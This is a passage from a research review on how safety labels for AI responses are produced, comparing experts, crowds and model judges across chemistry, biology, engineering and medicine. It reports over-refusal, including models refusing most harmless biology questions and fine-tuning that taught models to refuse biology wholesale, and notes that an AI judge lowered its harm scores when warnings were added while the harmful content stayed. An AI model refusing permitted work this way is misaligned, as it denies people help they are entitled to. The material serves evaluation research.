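Benchmark designers can use the judgments governments and international bodies have already made about which substances and activities are dangerous. For *SOSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with hazards named in official documents on subjects such as fire safety, controlled drugs and radioactive material. They added technical synonyms from scientific databases, then used a language model to write varied harmful requests based on these terms. The benchmark has 3,000 prompts, 500 each for biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

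GPT-4.1 rated how much knowledge a reader would need to understand each prompt. It rated 28 per cent as naming the hazard in plain language, 62 per cent as using technical terms, formulas or codes, and 10 per cent as needing professional or highly specialised knowledge. If these ratings are about right, a crowd annotator might have to look something up to recognise the hazard in nearly three quarters of the prompts. Searching for an unfamiliar name would often be enough, though, because these hazards appear on official lists.

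A regulation settles that a substance is hazardous, but somebody still has to judge each response. For this, the researchers used GPT-5 with a detailed policy. They checked it against their own labels on a sample of up to 1,200 responses from six models:

| Automatic judge | Agreement with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a detailed policy | 85% |
| Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier | 85% |
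| Keyword matching | 64% |
| WildGuard, an open safety classifier | 62% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44% |

Jiang and colleagues left out the responses they had marked "unsure". This is reasonable for a quick check of a judge, but specialist knowledge may have mattered most for those responses. The researchers also did the labelling themselves. Domain experts on the team had contributed to the prompts, but a pharmacologist did not necessarily label the pharmacology responses. The 85 per cent figure therefore measures the judge's agreement with the research team on cases the team felt sure about.

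The judge's ratings differ from its makers' on about one response in seven, so it can still tell very different models apart, but differences of a few points are less certain. DeepSeek-R1 broke the policy on 85 per cent of prompts and GPT-4.1 on 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-5 and 11 per cent for the best version of Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models did worst on pharmacology. GPT-4.1, for example, broke the policy on 85 per cent of the pharmacology prompts but 31 per cent of the chemistry ones. The researchers note that earlier safety benchmarks covered such fields less, and recommend involving domain experts in safety training. These models are from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently.

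### Harmless knowledge and harmful requests

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSci*, tried to test models' knowledge without using judges. They took facts about toxic chemicals, drugs, pathogens and other hazards from public databases and inserted them into more than 15,000 question templates, which a language model wrote and people checked. Most of the questions have fixed answers, so nobody needs to interpret a model's replies to them. The test has about 250,000 items in seven fields, including engineering.

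The benchmark separates safety knowledge, which a model should provide, from safety risks, which it should refuse to help with. First aid after chemical exposure is safety knowledge, and making a substance more toxic is a safety risk. To separate the two, the researchers adopted the rule that a model should not refuse to give information that a user could find on a public website or in a public data set.

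An annotator can apply much of this rule with a search engine. But when the researchers consulted scientists in several disciplines, they found "significant discrepancies in how domain experts classify specific queries". They accept that others may want to sort their questions differently.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on safety knowledge, with 80 per cent correct overall and 84 per cent in chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 93 per cent of the biology questions that the benchmark treats as harmless, and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 refused 89 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate the names of viruses and toxins with refusal. If so, the models are making the same mistake as an annotator who blocks a toxicologist because of alarming vocabulary.

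However, the supposedly harmless biology questions include some about pathogen genes and how toxic proteins work. Some biologists might prefer a chatbot to be cautious about these. SecureBio's experts chose their harmless prompts individually, and open models refused almost none of them. Because the two results come from different models, they cannot settle which standard is better, but they suggest that an "over-refusal rate" in biology depends heavily on who judged the questions harmless.

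The researchers then used a companion set of 1.5 million examples to fine-tune three small open models. In biology, the models became much better at refusing risky requests, but worse at answering harmless questions:

| Model | Risky biology requests handled safely, before and after | Harmless biology questions answered correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 95% | 56% → 42% |
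| Qwen3-14B | 37% → 90% | 65% → 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 86% | 75% → 42% |

The researchers concede that this training did not teach the models to distinguish knowledge from risk. The models seem to have learned something closer to "refuse biology". But in chemistry, all three improved on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A developer who looked only at refusals of risky requests would have judged the biology training a great success.

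### Scoring the two judgements separately

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asked specialists to make the two judgements separately. The benchmark has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 legitimate ones across 12 disciplines, based on regulated substances and documented incidents. For a sample of 173 questions, three PhD candidates in the relevant field independently judged a model's response. They checked its claims against the literature, worked out what the response would allow someone to do, and looked for missing steps. This took an average of 1.47 hours per response, before further rounds of review.

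The annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 4 for executability, which is how close it comes to a procedure that would work. A second score from 1 to 4 covered net-new risk, or how much the response adds to what people can already find. Finally they gave a single overall score for harm, from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was much better on the separate questions:

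| What the specialists scored | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Executability | 0.811 |
| Net-new risk | 0.768 |
| Overall harm, as a single score | 0.568 |
| Combined score | 0.832 |

The researchers attribute the disagreement to people weighing the two parts differently. One specialist may worry most about a detailed procedure with mild consequences, and another about a vague account of something catastrophic. If each has to give a single number, they may disagree even though they understand the text the same way.

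Better instructions may account for some of the improvement. The annotators had a sentence or more describing each level of executability and net-new risk, but the levels of overall harm were little more than "minor", "moderate" and "high". The combined score also has a built-in advantage. Li and colleagues calculate it as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8,

where H is the severity of the question from 1 to 5, R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, E is executability and N is net-new risk. H describes the question and not the response, so it does not depend on how the three specialists scored the answer. Multiplying all their scores by the same number can raise their measured agreement without any change in their judgement.

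At the extremes, the formula can score a useless response to a severe question higher than a useful response to a minor one. A completely unworkable response that contains only common knowledge has E = 1 and N = 1, so at the highest severity it scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25. A fully workable response with highly novel content scores only 1 × 8/8 = 1 at the lowest severity. Some safety teams might accept that ordering as a precaution, but it conflates the danger of the topic with the danger of the response.

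Judging net-new risk is also harder than applying the public-website rule in *SafeSci*. A response that contains only public facts can still save an attacker weeks of work by combining them, and *SciHazard* counts this as a risk. An annotator with a search engine can check whether each fact is public, but only someone who knows the field can estimate how hard it would have been to find and combine the facts.

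Models did well on the part of the task that resembles looking something up. Three leading models voted on the severity of each question, using written rules and official control lists. On a sample of 360 questions, their verdict matched the domain experts' 91 per cent of the time and was never more than one level away.

Judging the responses was harder for the models. The researchers measured agreement between automatic scores and the specialists' combined scores with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.15 when it gave one overall score, but 0.77 when it first drew up a checklist of what a workable answer would need, compared the response with it, and searched the web for each claim. The comparison favours the checklist method, which uses the same formula as the specialists' combined score. This kind of kappa is also low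 for a judge that is consistently too severe, even if it ranks the responses correctly. But rank correlation, which ignores such an offset, was also much lower for the single score (0.44 against 0.81).

A further experiment tested whether the judges noticed when a procedure would no longer work. The researchers changed critical values in responses to 200 harmful questions. Judges that gave one overall score barely changed it, while the score from the checklist method fell by 27 per cent. Another judge, which rated how convincing and specific responses were, lowered its scores by 54 per cent when the researchers added safety warnings but left the harmful content in place. Three years after ChemCrow, a much stronger model could still judge a technical text by its appearance if nobody made it check the details.

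Crowd annotators might make the same mistakes, but these benchmarks do not measure how often. *SOSBench*, *SafeSci* and *SciHazard* compare models with experts, with the researchers' own labels or with fixed answers, but none compares crowd and expert labels on the same responses. The 173 responses in *SciHazard* would suit such a comparison, because the separate scores could show whether crowd annotators miss that a procedure would work or that it adds anything new. The researchers would first have to decide whether showing the responses to crowd annotators was safe.

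## Engineering: how hazard recognition depends on experience

Few studies have looked directly at how annotators judge engineering advice from AI systems. The *SafeSci* benchmark includes engineering questions, but it scores models against fixed answers. OpenAI's experiment with bad car maintenance advice tested how the advice affected a model, not whether people noticed that it was bad. *Large Language Models in Fire Engineering* (2024) is slightly more relevant because it checks answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard, in versions long out of date, against specialist knowledge of fire safety. General questions got broad and sometimes inaccurate answers, and more detailed questions got better ones. People who don't know the field will probably ask general questions, but the paper did not test whether they would spot the inaccuracies.

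There is much more research on how people recognise physical hazards at work. Many of these studies use pictures or plans, so that people with different experience can search the same scene for a known set of hazards.

### Searching the same scene

In *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards* (2018), Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues projected 32 panoramic images of a stone quarry around each of 49 people. Twenty-four of the images contained a total of 101 hazards, such as unsecured gas cylinders and an uncovered hole in the floor, and the other eight contained none. People had up to two minutes per image and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard.

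| Group | People | Average years in mining | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| New miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Students on mining courses | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

Nobody found more than 78 per cent of the hazards, although earlier researchers had counted 90 per cent as mastery. Only the difference between safety professionals and students was statistically significant. The experienced miners had 13 more years in the industry than the new ones and found 6 percentage points more of the hazards, but in groups this small that difference could be due to chance.

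An earlier construction study found even less benefit from experience. In *Hazard recognition and risk perception in construction*, Perlman, Sacks and Barak (2014) asked 61 people to find the hazards in a typical building project. Superintendents with many years on site missed some of them, and skill had no apparent correlation with work experience or hours of safety training. According to Eiter and colleagues, the researchers had expected the superintendents to do best, but safety directors did better than both the superintendents and a group of civil engineering students. Perlman and colleagues credited the directors' experience and formal safety training. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for training hours, unless the benefit comes from having a job that consists of looking for hazards.

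A developer who wants expert labels for building advice might therefore do better with a safety engineer than with a builder who has spent longer on site. But even a safety engineer will miss some hazards. The professionals in the quarry study overlooked 39 per cent of them, so one expert's quick verdict that a text is safe is weak evidence.

### Which hazards people miss

Nearly everyone misses some kinds of hazard. For *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) used 16 photographs of real building work. Seventeen safety professionals with more than 300 years' combined experience had worked together to list the hazards in each one. The researchers then showed each of 287 construction workers, who had an average of 13 years in the industry, two of the photographs, chosen at random.

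| Source of danger | Hazards in the photographs | Average share of workers who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 46 | over 60% |
| Electricity | 9 | 44% |
| Motion | 27 | over 42% |
| Temperature | 10 | over 42% |
| Pressure | 5 | 15% |
| Chemicals | 13 | 8% |
| Radiation | 5 | 5% |

The figures for pressure and radiation come from only five hazards each, but the gap between gravity and chemicals is too wide to be explained by the choice of photographs. Anyone can see that a ledge has no railing, but a container of solvent looks harmless to someone who doesn't know what the solvent does. A majority vote among these workers would probably miss nearly all the chemical hazards.

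Eiter and colleagues also found that recognition depended on the type of hazard. People spotted fewer than half of the fire and electrical hazards, but around 80 per cent of those involving machinery, hand tools and hoisting. The researchers suggest that people recognise the dangers that injure miners most often. However, hoisting accounted for only 17 of the roughly 17,000 accidents in their data, and the images contained just one hoisting hazard, which may have been easy to see.

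### Reading plans instead of looking at sites

The closest parallel to an annotator reading a chatbot's answer is a designer reading a plan. For *Measuring and improving designer hazard recognition skill*, Hallowell and Hansen (2016) watched crews carry out 12 typical pieces of construction work and interviewed people to establish what the hazards were. They then gave 17 designers only the design documents. About a quarter of the hazards could not be recognised from the documents. The designers found 51 per cent of the rest, or about 38 per cent of the total (0.75 × 0.51).

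Experience did help in engineering. Designers who had worked on building sites scored 45 per cent higher than those who had not. *Design hazard identification and the link to site experience* (Hayne, Kumar and Hare, 2017) found a similar association in tests of students and working designers. A plan shows the finished building, so the reader has to imagine people putting it up, which is presumably easier for someone who has seen it done.

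The quarter of hazards that nobody could find matters for labelling too. If a chatbot explains how to take down an interior wall, the danger depends on whether that wall holds up the floor above. A structural engineer can't tell this from the text, but would notice if the answer never told the user to check.

Brief training made a large difference in some of these studies. Hallowell and Hansen introduced their designers to a memory aid that lists sources of energy, much like the categories in the table above, and recognition rose by 27 per cent. *Experimental field testing of a real-time construction hazard identification and transmission technique* (Albert, Hallowell and Kleiner, 2014) followed six construction crews, who at first recognised and communicated 54 per cent of hazards. With the new technique, they reached 77 per cent while planning the work and found another 6 per cent while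 doing it. *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017) reports tests of three such methods with 103 workers over more than 3,000 hours of observation.

Adding a short list of energy sources to a labelling guideline takes almost no effort. The list would remind an annotator to ask about pressure or chemicals, but it wouldn't identify which chemicals are dangerous. Uddin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that safety checklists can cause tunnel vision, where people look only for what is on the list.

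### How far the findings carry over to text

An annotator's task is in several ways harder than searching a picture. The people in these studies knew they were looking for hazards. A warning missing from a paragraph is also harder to see than a railing missing from a photograph, because it leaves no visible gap. Presentation mattered too in the study by Perlman and colleagues, whose participants found more hazards when they toured a virtual building site than when they studied photographs and documents. Fluent writing can also mislead. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025), a review of error rates, cites a study in which people often rated incorrect programming answers highly because they were fluent and confident. Even the least experienced people in the quarry study were taking mining courses or already had some training, so crowd annotators would probably do worse.

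In another way the annotator's task is easier, because noticing one hazard is enough to label a response harmful. The quarry images with hazards had about four each. Someone with a 47 per cent chance of noticing each of four hazards has a 92 per cent chance of noticing at least one, if the chances are independent. So the students, who missed more than half of the hazards, might still have labelled most of the dangerous images correctly. A text like the garlic recipe contains only one hazard, so the annotator doesn't have this advantage.

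The studies also provide little evidence about false alarms. Eiter and colleagues included images with no hazards, but their published results cover only the share of real hazards that people found, so a person who pressed the button at every object might have scored well.

### Searching by procedure

When engineers design a chemical plant or a braking system, they use procedures that force a team to ask the same questions about every part, including parts that look harmless, instead of relying on one person's ability to spot hazards.

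One of the most widely used is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a systematic examination of a process to find problems that may endanger people or equipment, or prevent efficient operation. A team divides the system into sections and combines each property of a section, such as flow or temperature, with guide words like "no", "more" and "less". For each combination that could really happen, the team fills in a row of a worksheet. For a tank that heats water, one row might be:

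| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow into the tank | Inlet valve stuck shut | No cold water arrives, so the tank may overheat | Controller turns the heater off when the thermometer reads high | Add a separate cut-off in case the thermometer fails |

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the way a system is controlled. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as a chain from losses to hazards to unsafe control actions to safety constraints, and notes that it can find dangers that arise when every component works as designed. For the same tank, the steps are:

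1. Name the loss to prevent, such as somebody being scalded.
2. Name the hazard, a state of the whole system that could lead to that loss. Here, water leaves the tank at more than 90 °C.
3. Draw the control structure. A controller switches on the heater, and a thermometer reports the temperature back to the controller.
4. Take each command and ask whether it could cause the hazard if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, stops it too soon or continues it too long. Heating for too long could.
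5. Ask why that might happen, and write a constraint to prevent it. The thermometer might read low, so the heater must cut out at a fixed temperature whatever the thermometer reads.

These procedures help with errors of omission because they leave a blank for someone to fill in. An annotator who reads a description of the tank has no particular reason to think about a stuck valve, but a HAZOP team has to consider "no flow" even if nobody was worried about it. The procedure still depends on what the team knows. If nobody realises that incoming cold water keeps the temperature down, the team may write "no consequence".

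### Language models as hazard analysts

These worksheets take experts a lot of time, so engineers have tried giving the work to language models. In an early test, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 STPA questions about three versions of the water tank, then marked every word of the answers (*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*). They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the answers and something incorrect in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest tank to 36 per cent for the most complicated.

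In one answer, ChatGPT correctly said that opening the inlet valve too early would not overheat the water, but wrongly explained that the valve has no effect on the temperature. An annotator who checked only the conclusion would have passed the answer. In a preliminary trial, before the researchers told it that overheating was the only danger to consider, ChatGPT also raised a useful point they hadn't asked about, that the water might freeze.

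Other tests of models from that period had mixed results. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides from MIT, reports that ChatGPT could not produce a single satellite hazard that met the rules of the STPA handbook, even with the handbook uploaded. It instead named component faults, which STPA treats as possible causes of a hazard. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues thought ChatGPT inadequate by itself but possibly better than human experts when used in a carefully designed process. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked product safety professionals to review ChatGPT 3.5's analyses of six products, including window blinds and fire extinguishers. The model was better at brainstorming ways a product might fail than at the rest of the analysis, and its guidance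 seemed generic and occasionally outlandish.

Results from 2025 also differ. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models completed parts of real STPA analyses. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each did a whole analysis alone. Completing part of an engineer's analysis is easier than doing a whole one, which may explain much of the difference.

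In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant diagram and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. A newer system, which Liang and Sin (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, drafts about 200 rows in 20 minutes, but they had too little industrial data to measure how many were right.

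Missed hazards are harder to count than wrongly listed ones. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify before a system is in use that a list of its hazards is complete. Siddique also argues that a model's draft may narrow an engineer's own search, because checking the listed hazards is easier than looking for missing ones. The paper recommends that engineers do their own analysis before seeing the model's. Siddique draws this argument from research into automation in other fields and does not test it on engineers.

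### Rating the danger of a car fault

The largest recent test covers a single fault in cars, where the engine or motor produces drive force the driver didn't ask for. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial safety projects, each with the fault in a different traffic situation. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest.

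Nine models, including GPT-5.5, first had to describe what could happen and who was at risk. They usually identified the right people, but the best score for the chain of events was only 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to missing context, such as the slope of the road. But the scenario summary in their printed example doesn't mention a slope, so the models may have lost points partly for not guessing what the engineers knew.

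The models then rated how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A fixed table turns these three ratings into a risk class. The best macro F1 for the risk class was 0.26. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and distance scored 0.17, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Some of the errors would have left a dangerous fault without special safety measures. In 15 per cent of the cases where the engineers had decided such measures were necessary, the models classified ordinary quality control as enough. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning first raised that figure to 41 per cent overall, and from 11 to 39 per cent for the most serious class in the data.

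Models also made the opposite mistake. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 kilometres per hour with a vulnerable road user crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision, which put the fault in class B. The model gave the same ratings for severity and frequency but rated the situation almost uncontrollable, and that difference alone moved the fault to class D, the highest class.

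## Where experts disagree with one another

In the test of car faults, Wu and colleagues counted every departure from the safety engineers' ratings as a model's mistake. Most comparisons between experts and others likewise treat an expert's label as the correct one. That is fair only if another expert would have given the same label, and physicians often disagree. Their verdicts were split in HealthBench, and some of GPT-4's replies to German patients were flagged by only one physician.

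### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in mental health. They wrote prompts about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote 90 responses each. Three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 responses without knowing which model had written them, producing 1,080 annotations. Each annotation consisted of eight ratings, on scales that described every level from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings.

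They still agreed poorly on everything they rated:

| What the psychiatrists rated | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
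| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

By a common convention, an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor. Averaging more raters helps, because if one rater's reliability is r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reaching a reliability of 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take about 16 psychiatrists per response for likelihood of harm and 32 for boundaries.

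The boundaries rating covered how clearly a response explained the model's limits and when to see a professional. Its alpha is below zero, which means two ratings of the same response differed more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. A steady gap between raters can cause this. If one rater always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, they would disagree on every response, but two ratings drawn at random would differ only about half the time. The real gap was nearly as steady, because one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 responses, and Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of those.

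The low figures for harm are harder to interpret. The psychiatrists' average harm ratings ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 on a scale where 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so they considered most of the responses fairly safe. When responses differ so little, even small disagreements make up most of the variation. These psychiatrists might well have agreed about a response that told someone to stop taking essential medication.

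Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the psychiatrists' ratings of each response lay from their mean. They found disagreement on every subject, and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. On this measure, ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would score 0.67. Responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts scored 0.598 and those that risked supporting self-harm 0.566, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although responses about hallucinations scored slightly higher than either, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale.

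### Three clinical approaches

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A, a child psychiatrist, first asked whether a response could hurt someone. A generally passed responses that avoided active harm, even if they did little good, and gave the highest ratings overall. Rater B, who treats adults, cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. B said a response could be safe but "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest ratings overall.

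These approaches help explain the dispute about boundaries. C gave high marks only if a response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot cannot know how isolated someone is or whom they could consult. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically defensible and conclude that averaging the two produces a label that matches nobody's judgement.

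Giving the same rating to 92 per cent of responses can be a sign of carelessness. But C could explain the standard behind those ratings in the interview, so the researchers are probably right that the disagreement was principled. However, high ratings on the printed harm scale mean little or no harm, and the researchers take C's harm ratings, the highest of the three, as a sign that C saw the most danger. If C used that scale, C saw the least harm in the responses but was still the least satisfied with their disclaimers and empathy.

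The wording may also explain part of the dispute. The scale required a "clear role statement" for a 4, and C seems to have taken this literally. If the experts had instead been asked whether the response said it came from an AI, A and C would probably have given the same answers, though they would still have disagreed about whether it should say so.

The study involved only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. They rated each response once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted their own earlier ratings.

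### Two oncologists and 50 lung cancer cases

Cancer specialists have more laboratory evidence to go on than psychiatrists. At a molecular tumour board, they meet to choose treatments based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) invented 500 lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. For 50 of these cases, two oncologists independently labelled the proposal as supported by the evidence, partially supported, unsupported, or lacking enough information to decide. "Partially supported" meant that the drug suited the tumour, but something about the patient called for a specialist's review.

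One oncologist matched the benchmark's own label in all 50 cases. The other matched it in 34, so the two agreed with each other in 34 cases as well, a kappa of 0.553. Their agreement varied greatly with the type of case:

| Benchmark's label | Cases | Both oncologists agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 20 | 19 |
| Partially supported | 10 | 8 |
| Supported | 10 | 6 |
| Insufficient information | 10 | 1 |

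In seven of the 16 disputes, important information was missing. The first oncologist strictly applied the written definitions, which required information about the patient's general fitness and earlier treatment, while the second thought the genetic evidence was enough. In three other disputes, they disagreed about a drug that is approved for the patient's type of tumour but may not be the best choice.

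The researchers picked 30 of the 50 cases because AI systems disagreed about them, so the oncologists would presumably agree more often on routine cases. Even on this difficult set, the oncologists disagreed only once about a drug that the benchmark classed as unsupported. A developer could reasonably trust either oncologist to catch a plainly wrong drug, but would get very different labels for incomplete files depending on which one it hired.

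### When experts agree

Experts in other fields also agree more on easy cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent on borderline abnormalities. In another study they cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. Some disagreement between experts must therefore come from inconsistency in each expert's own judgments rather than from differences in approach.

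More detailed instructions also seem to help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with various levels of suicide risk. Three mental health clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. They filled in a 30-item form based on specific criteria instead of choosing a point on a broad scale. Their alpha was 0.77 on a subject the psychiatrists had disagreed about.

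The two studies used different conversations and different raters, so the form may not fully explain the difference in agreement. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and practised together beforehand. The researchers also checked the clinicians' agreement and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Some of the agreement may reflect a way of rating shared within the company.

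The most common remaining disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The form may contribute to this, because one serious failing is enough for the worst rating. If one clinician thinks a chatbot gave an adequate crisis contact and another doesn't, their ratings can be at opposite extremes.

*A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google study, found higher agreement both among experts and among non-experts when they answered precise yes-or-no questions than when they used rating scales. The NOHARM physicians, who judged specific clinical actions, reached 95.5 per cent concordance.

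Settled guidelines are a less reliable sign that experts will agree. Jafari and colleagues note that clinical guidance is less prescriptive for ADHD, yet the psychiatrists in their study agreed most on that subject. The researchers also point out that existing guidelines were written for clinicians who look after a patient over time, not for rating a single reply. Bentley's team had to turn such guidelines into criteria for a chatbot before clinicians could apply them.

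Agreement between experts can depend more on the question they are asked than on which experts are chosen. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical models in different languages, two graders judged the same 128 answers. They agreed well on clinical correctness (a kappa of 0.70) but poorly on harm (0.22). Nearly all the disputes about harm concerned unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to someone describing an emergency. The rubric had not specified whether a reply that recommends nothing dangerous but leaves the person without help counted as harm.

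Clinicians' preferences can also appear to conflict with their own judgements of harmlessness. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons from more than 700 clinicians, who chose the better of two answers and also scored answers for harmlessness. The model they preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18 per cent of ratings, while the model second from last in the preference ranking failed in 7 per cent. The models had not all answered the same cases, so these rates don't establish which model is safer. But a developer who asked clinicians only which answer they preferred would have missed these failures.

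### Policy experts and the crowd

Companies often get their gold labels from policy experts, not experts in medicine or chemistry. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared such labels with labels from 104 U.S. crowd annotators. Every annotator judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. According to the team's shorter paper, *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (2024), one in-house trust and safety expert supplied each gold label and five more verified it.

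The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert's gold label on 34 per cent of conversations. The crowd chose "safe" and the expert "unsafe" on 30 per cent of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4 per cent. Half of the conversations had a gold label of "unsafe", so the crowd rated about three fifths of those safe.

Some errors that look like missed subtle hazards appear to come from annotators not knowing the company's rules. In one conversation, a user looked forward to setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot responded enthusiastically. The gold label was "unsafe" because fireworks are regulated goods. An annotator who marked this conversation safe may have known that fireworks are dangerous, but not that the company had a rule about them.

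The experts and the crowd agreed least on whether a reply broke company-specific rules, with a score of 0.13 on a measure similar to alpha. Their agreement was 0.31 on harmful content and 0.40 on political content. Among the seven most common topics, they agreed best on health. This doesn't prove that the crowd could recognise medical hazards, because only about 7 per cent of the conversations were medical and the data set does not record the experts' backgrounds. If none of the experts had medical training, they could have missed the same hazards as the crowd.

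Wang and colleagues argue that staff are experts in the policy, while crowd annotators are experts in how a remark comes across in their own communities. This is a sensible way to read a dispute about sexism or fireworks, but not one about a lethal dose, where experience of a community doesn't help.

### Injury and acceptable risk

A safety label often combines two questions. "Would this injure someone?" is a factual question that knowledge of the field helps to answer. "Is that risk acceptable?" also depends on values, such as how much danger people should be free to accept and how many users should lose a helpful answer to protect one of them.

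Experts can disagree about whether advice is harmful because they estimate its risk differently or because they tolerate different levels of risk. Better evidence could settle only the first kind of disagreement. Suppose two toxicologists judge a chatbot's advice on pest control, and both tolerate a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 that someone who follows it will be seriously hurt. If one estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100, they will give the advice opposite labels. They would also give opposite labels if both estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, but one tolerated a risk of up to 1 in 100 and the other only up to 1 in 10,000.

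The toxicologists' estimates of the risk deserve serious attention, since someone who has never heard of the poison would put the risk near zero. They also know facts relevant to the acceptable limit, such as how bad the injury is and whether a safer product exists. But they can't learn from toxicology how to weigh a stranger's freedom against that stranger's safety. Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about psychiatrists. Patients, carers and community health workers may have their own views of what a chatbot should do, and relying only on clinicians means that the clinicians' views prevail.

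In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Rater B's worry that a cold reply will drive people away is a prediction, and researchers could test it by measuring how many users seek help afterward. They could test C's preferred reminders in the same way. So some of the conflict that Jafari's team calls irreducible may come from factual questions that nobody has answered yet. Other factual questions may be beyond what experts can currently judge, and the team cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

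Some evidence suggests that asking separate questions helps. The *SciHazard* specialists agreed much better on whether a procedure would work and what it added to public knowledge than on its overall harm. However, Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed only slightly more about criteria with value-laden wording, and that such wording explained about 1 per cent of the variation in disagreement. They used language models to decide which wording was value-laden, and the models agreed only moderately, so the real effect could be stronger.

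### What to do with a split label

One option is adjudication, where the experts discuss a disputed response or a senior colleague decides. This suits factual disputes, which may be settled when one expert points out a drug interaction that the other overlooked. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would work for their psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion can produce conformity, and that someone would have to give up a defensible clinical approach. They did not test this, since the psychiatrists discussed only practice examples.

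Adjudicating disagreements takes more of the experts' time, and the final label hides how divided they were. If they differ in values, the label may record only the view of the most senior or persuasive person. Publishing the original level of agreement alongside the final labels reduces this problem. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* settles its graders' disputes but also reports a reliability of 0.22 for the harm labels.

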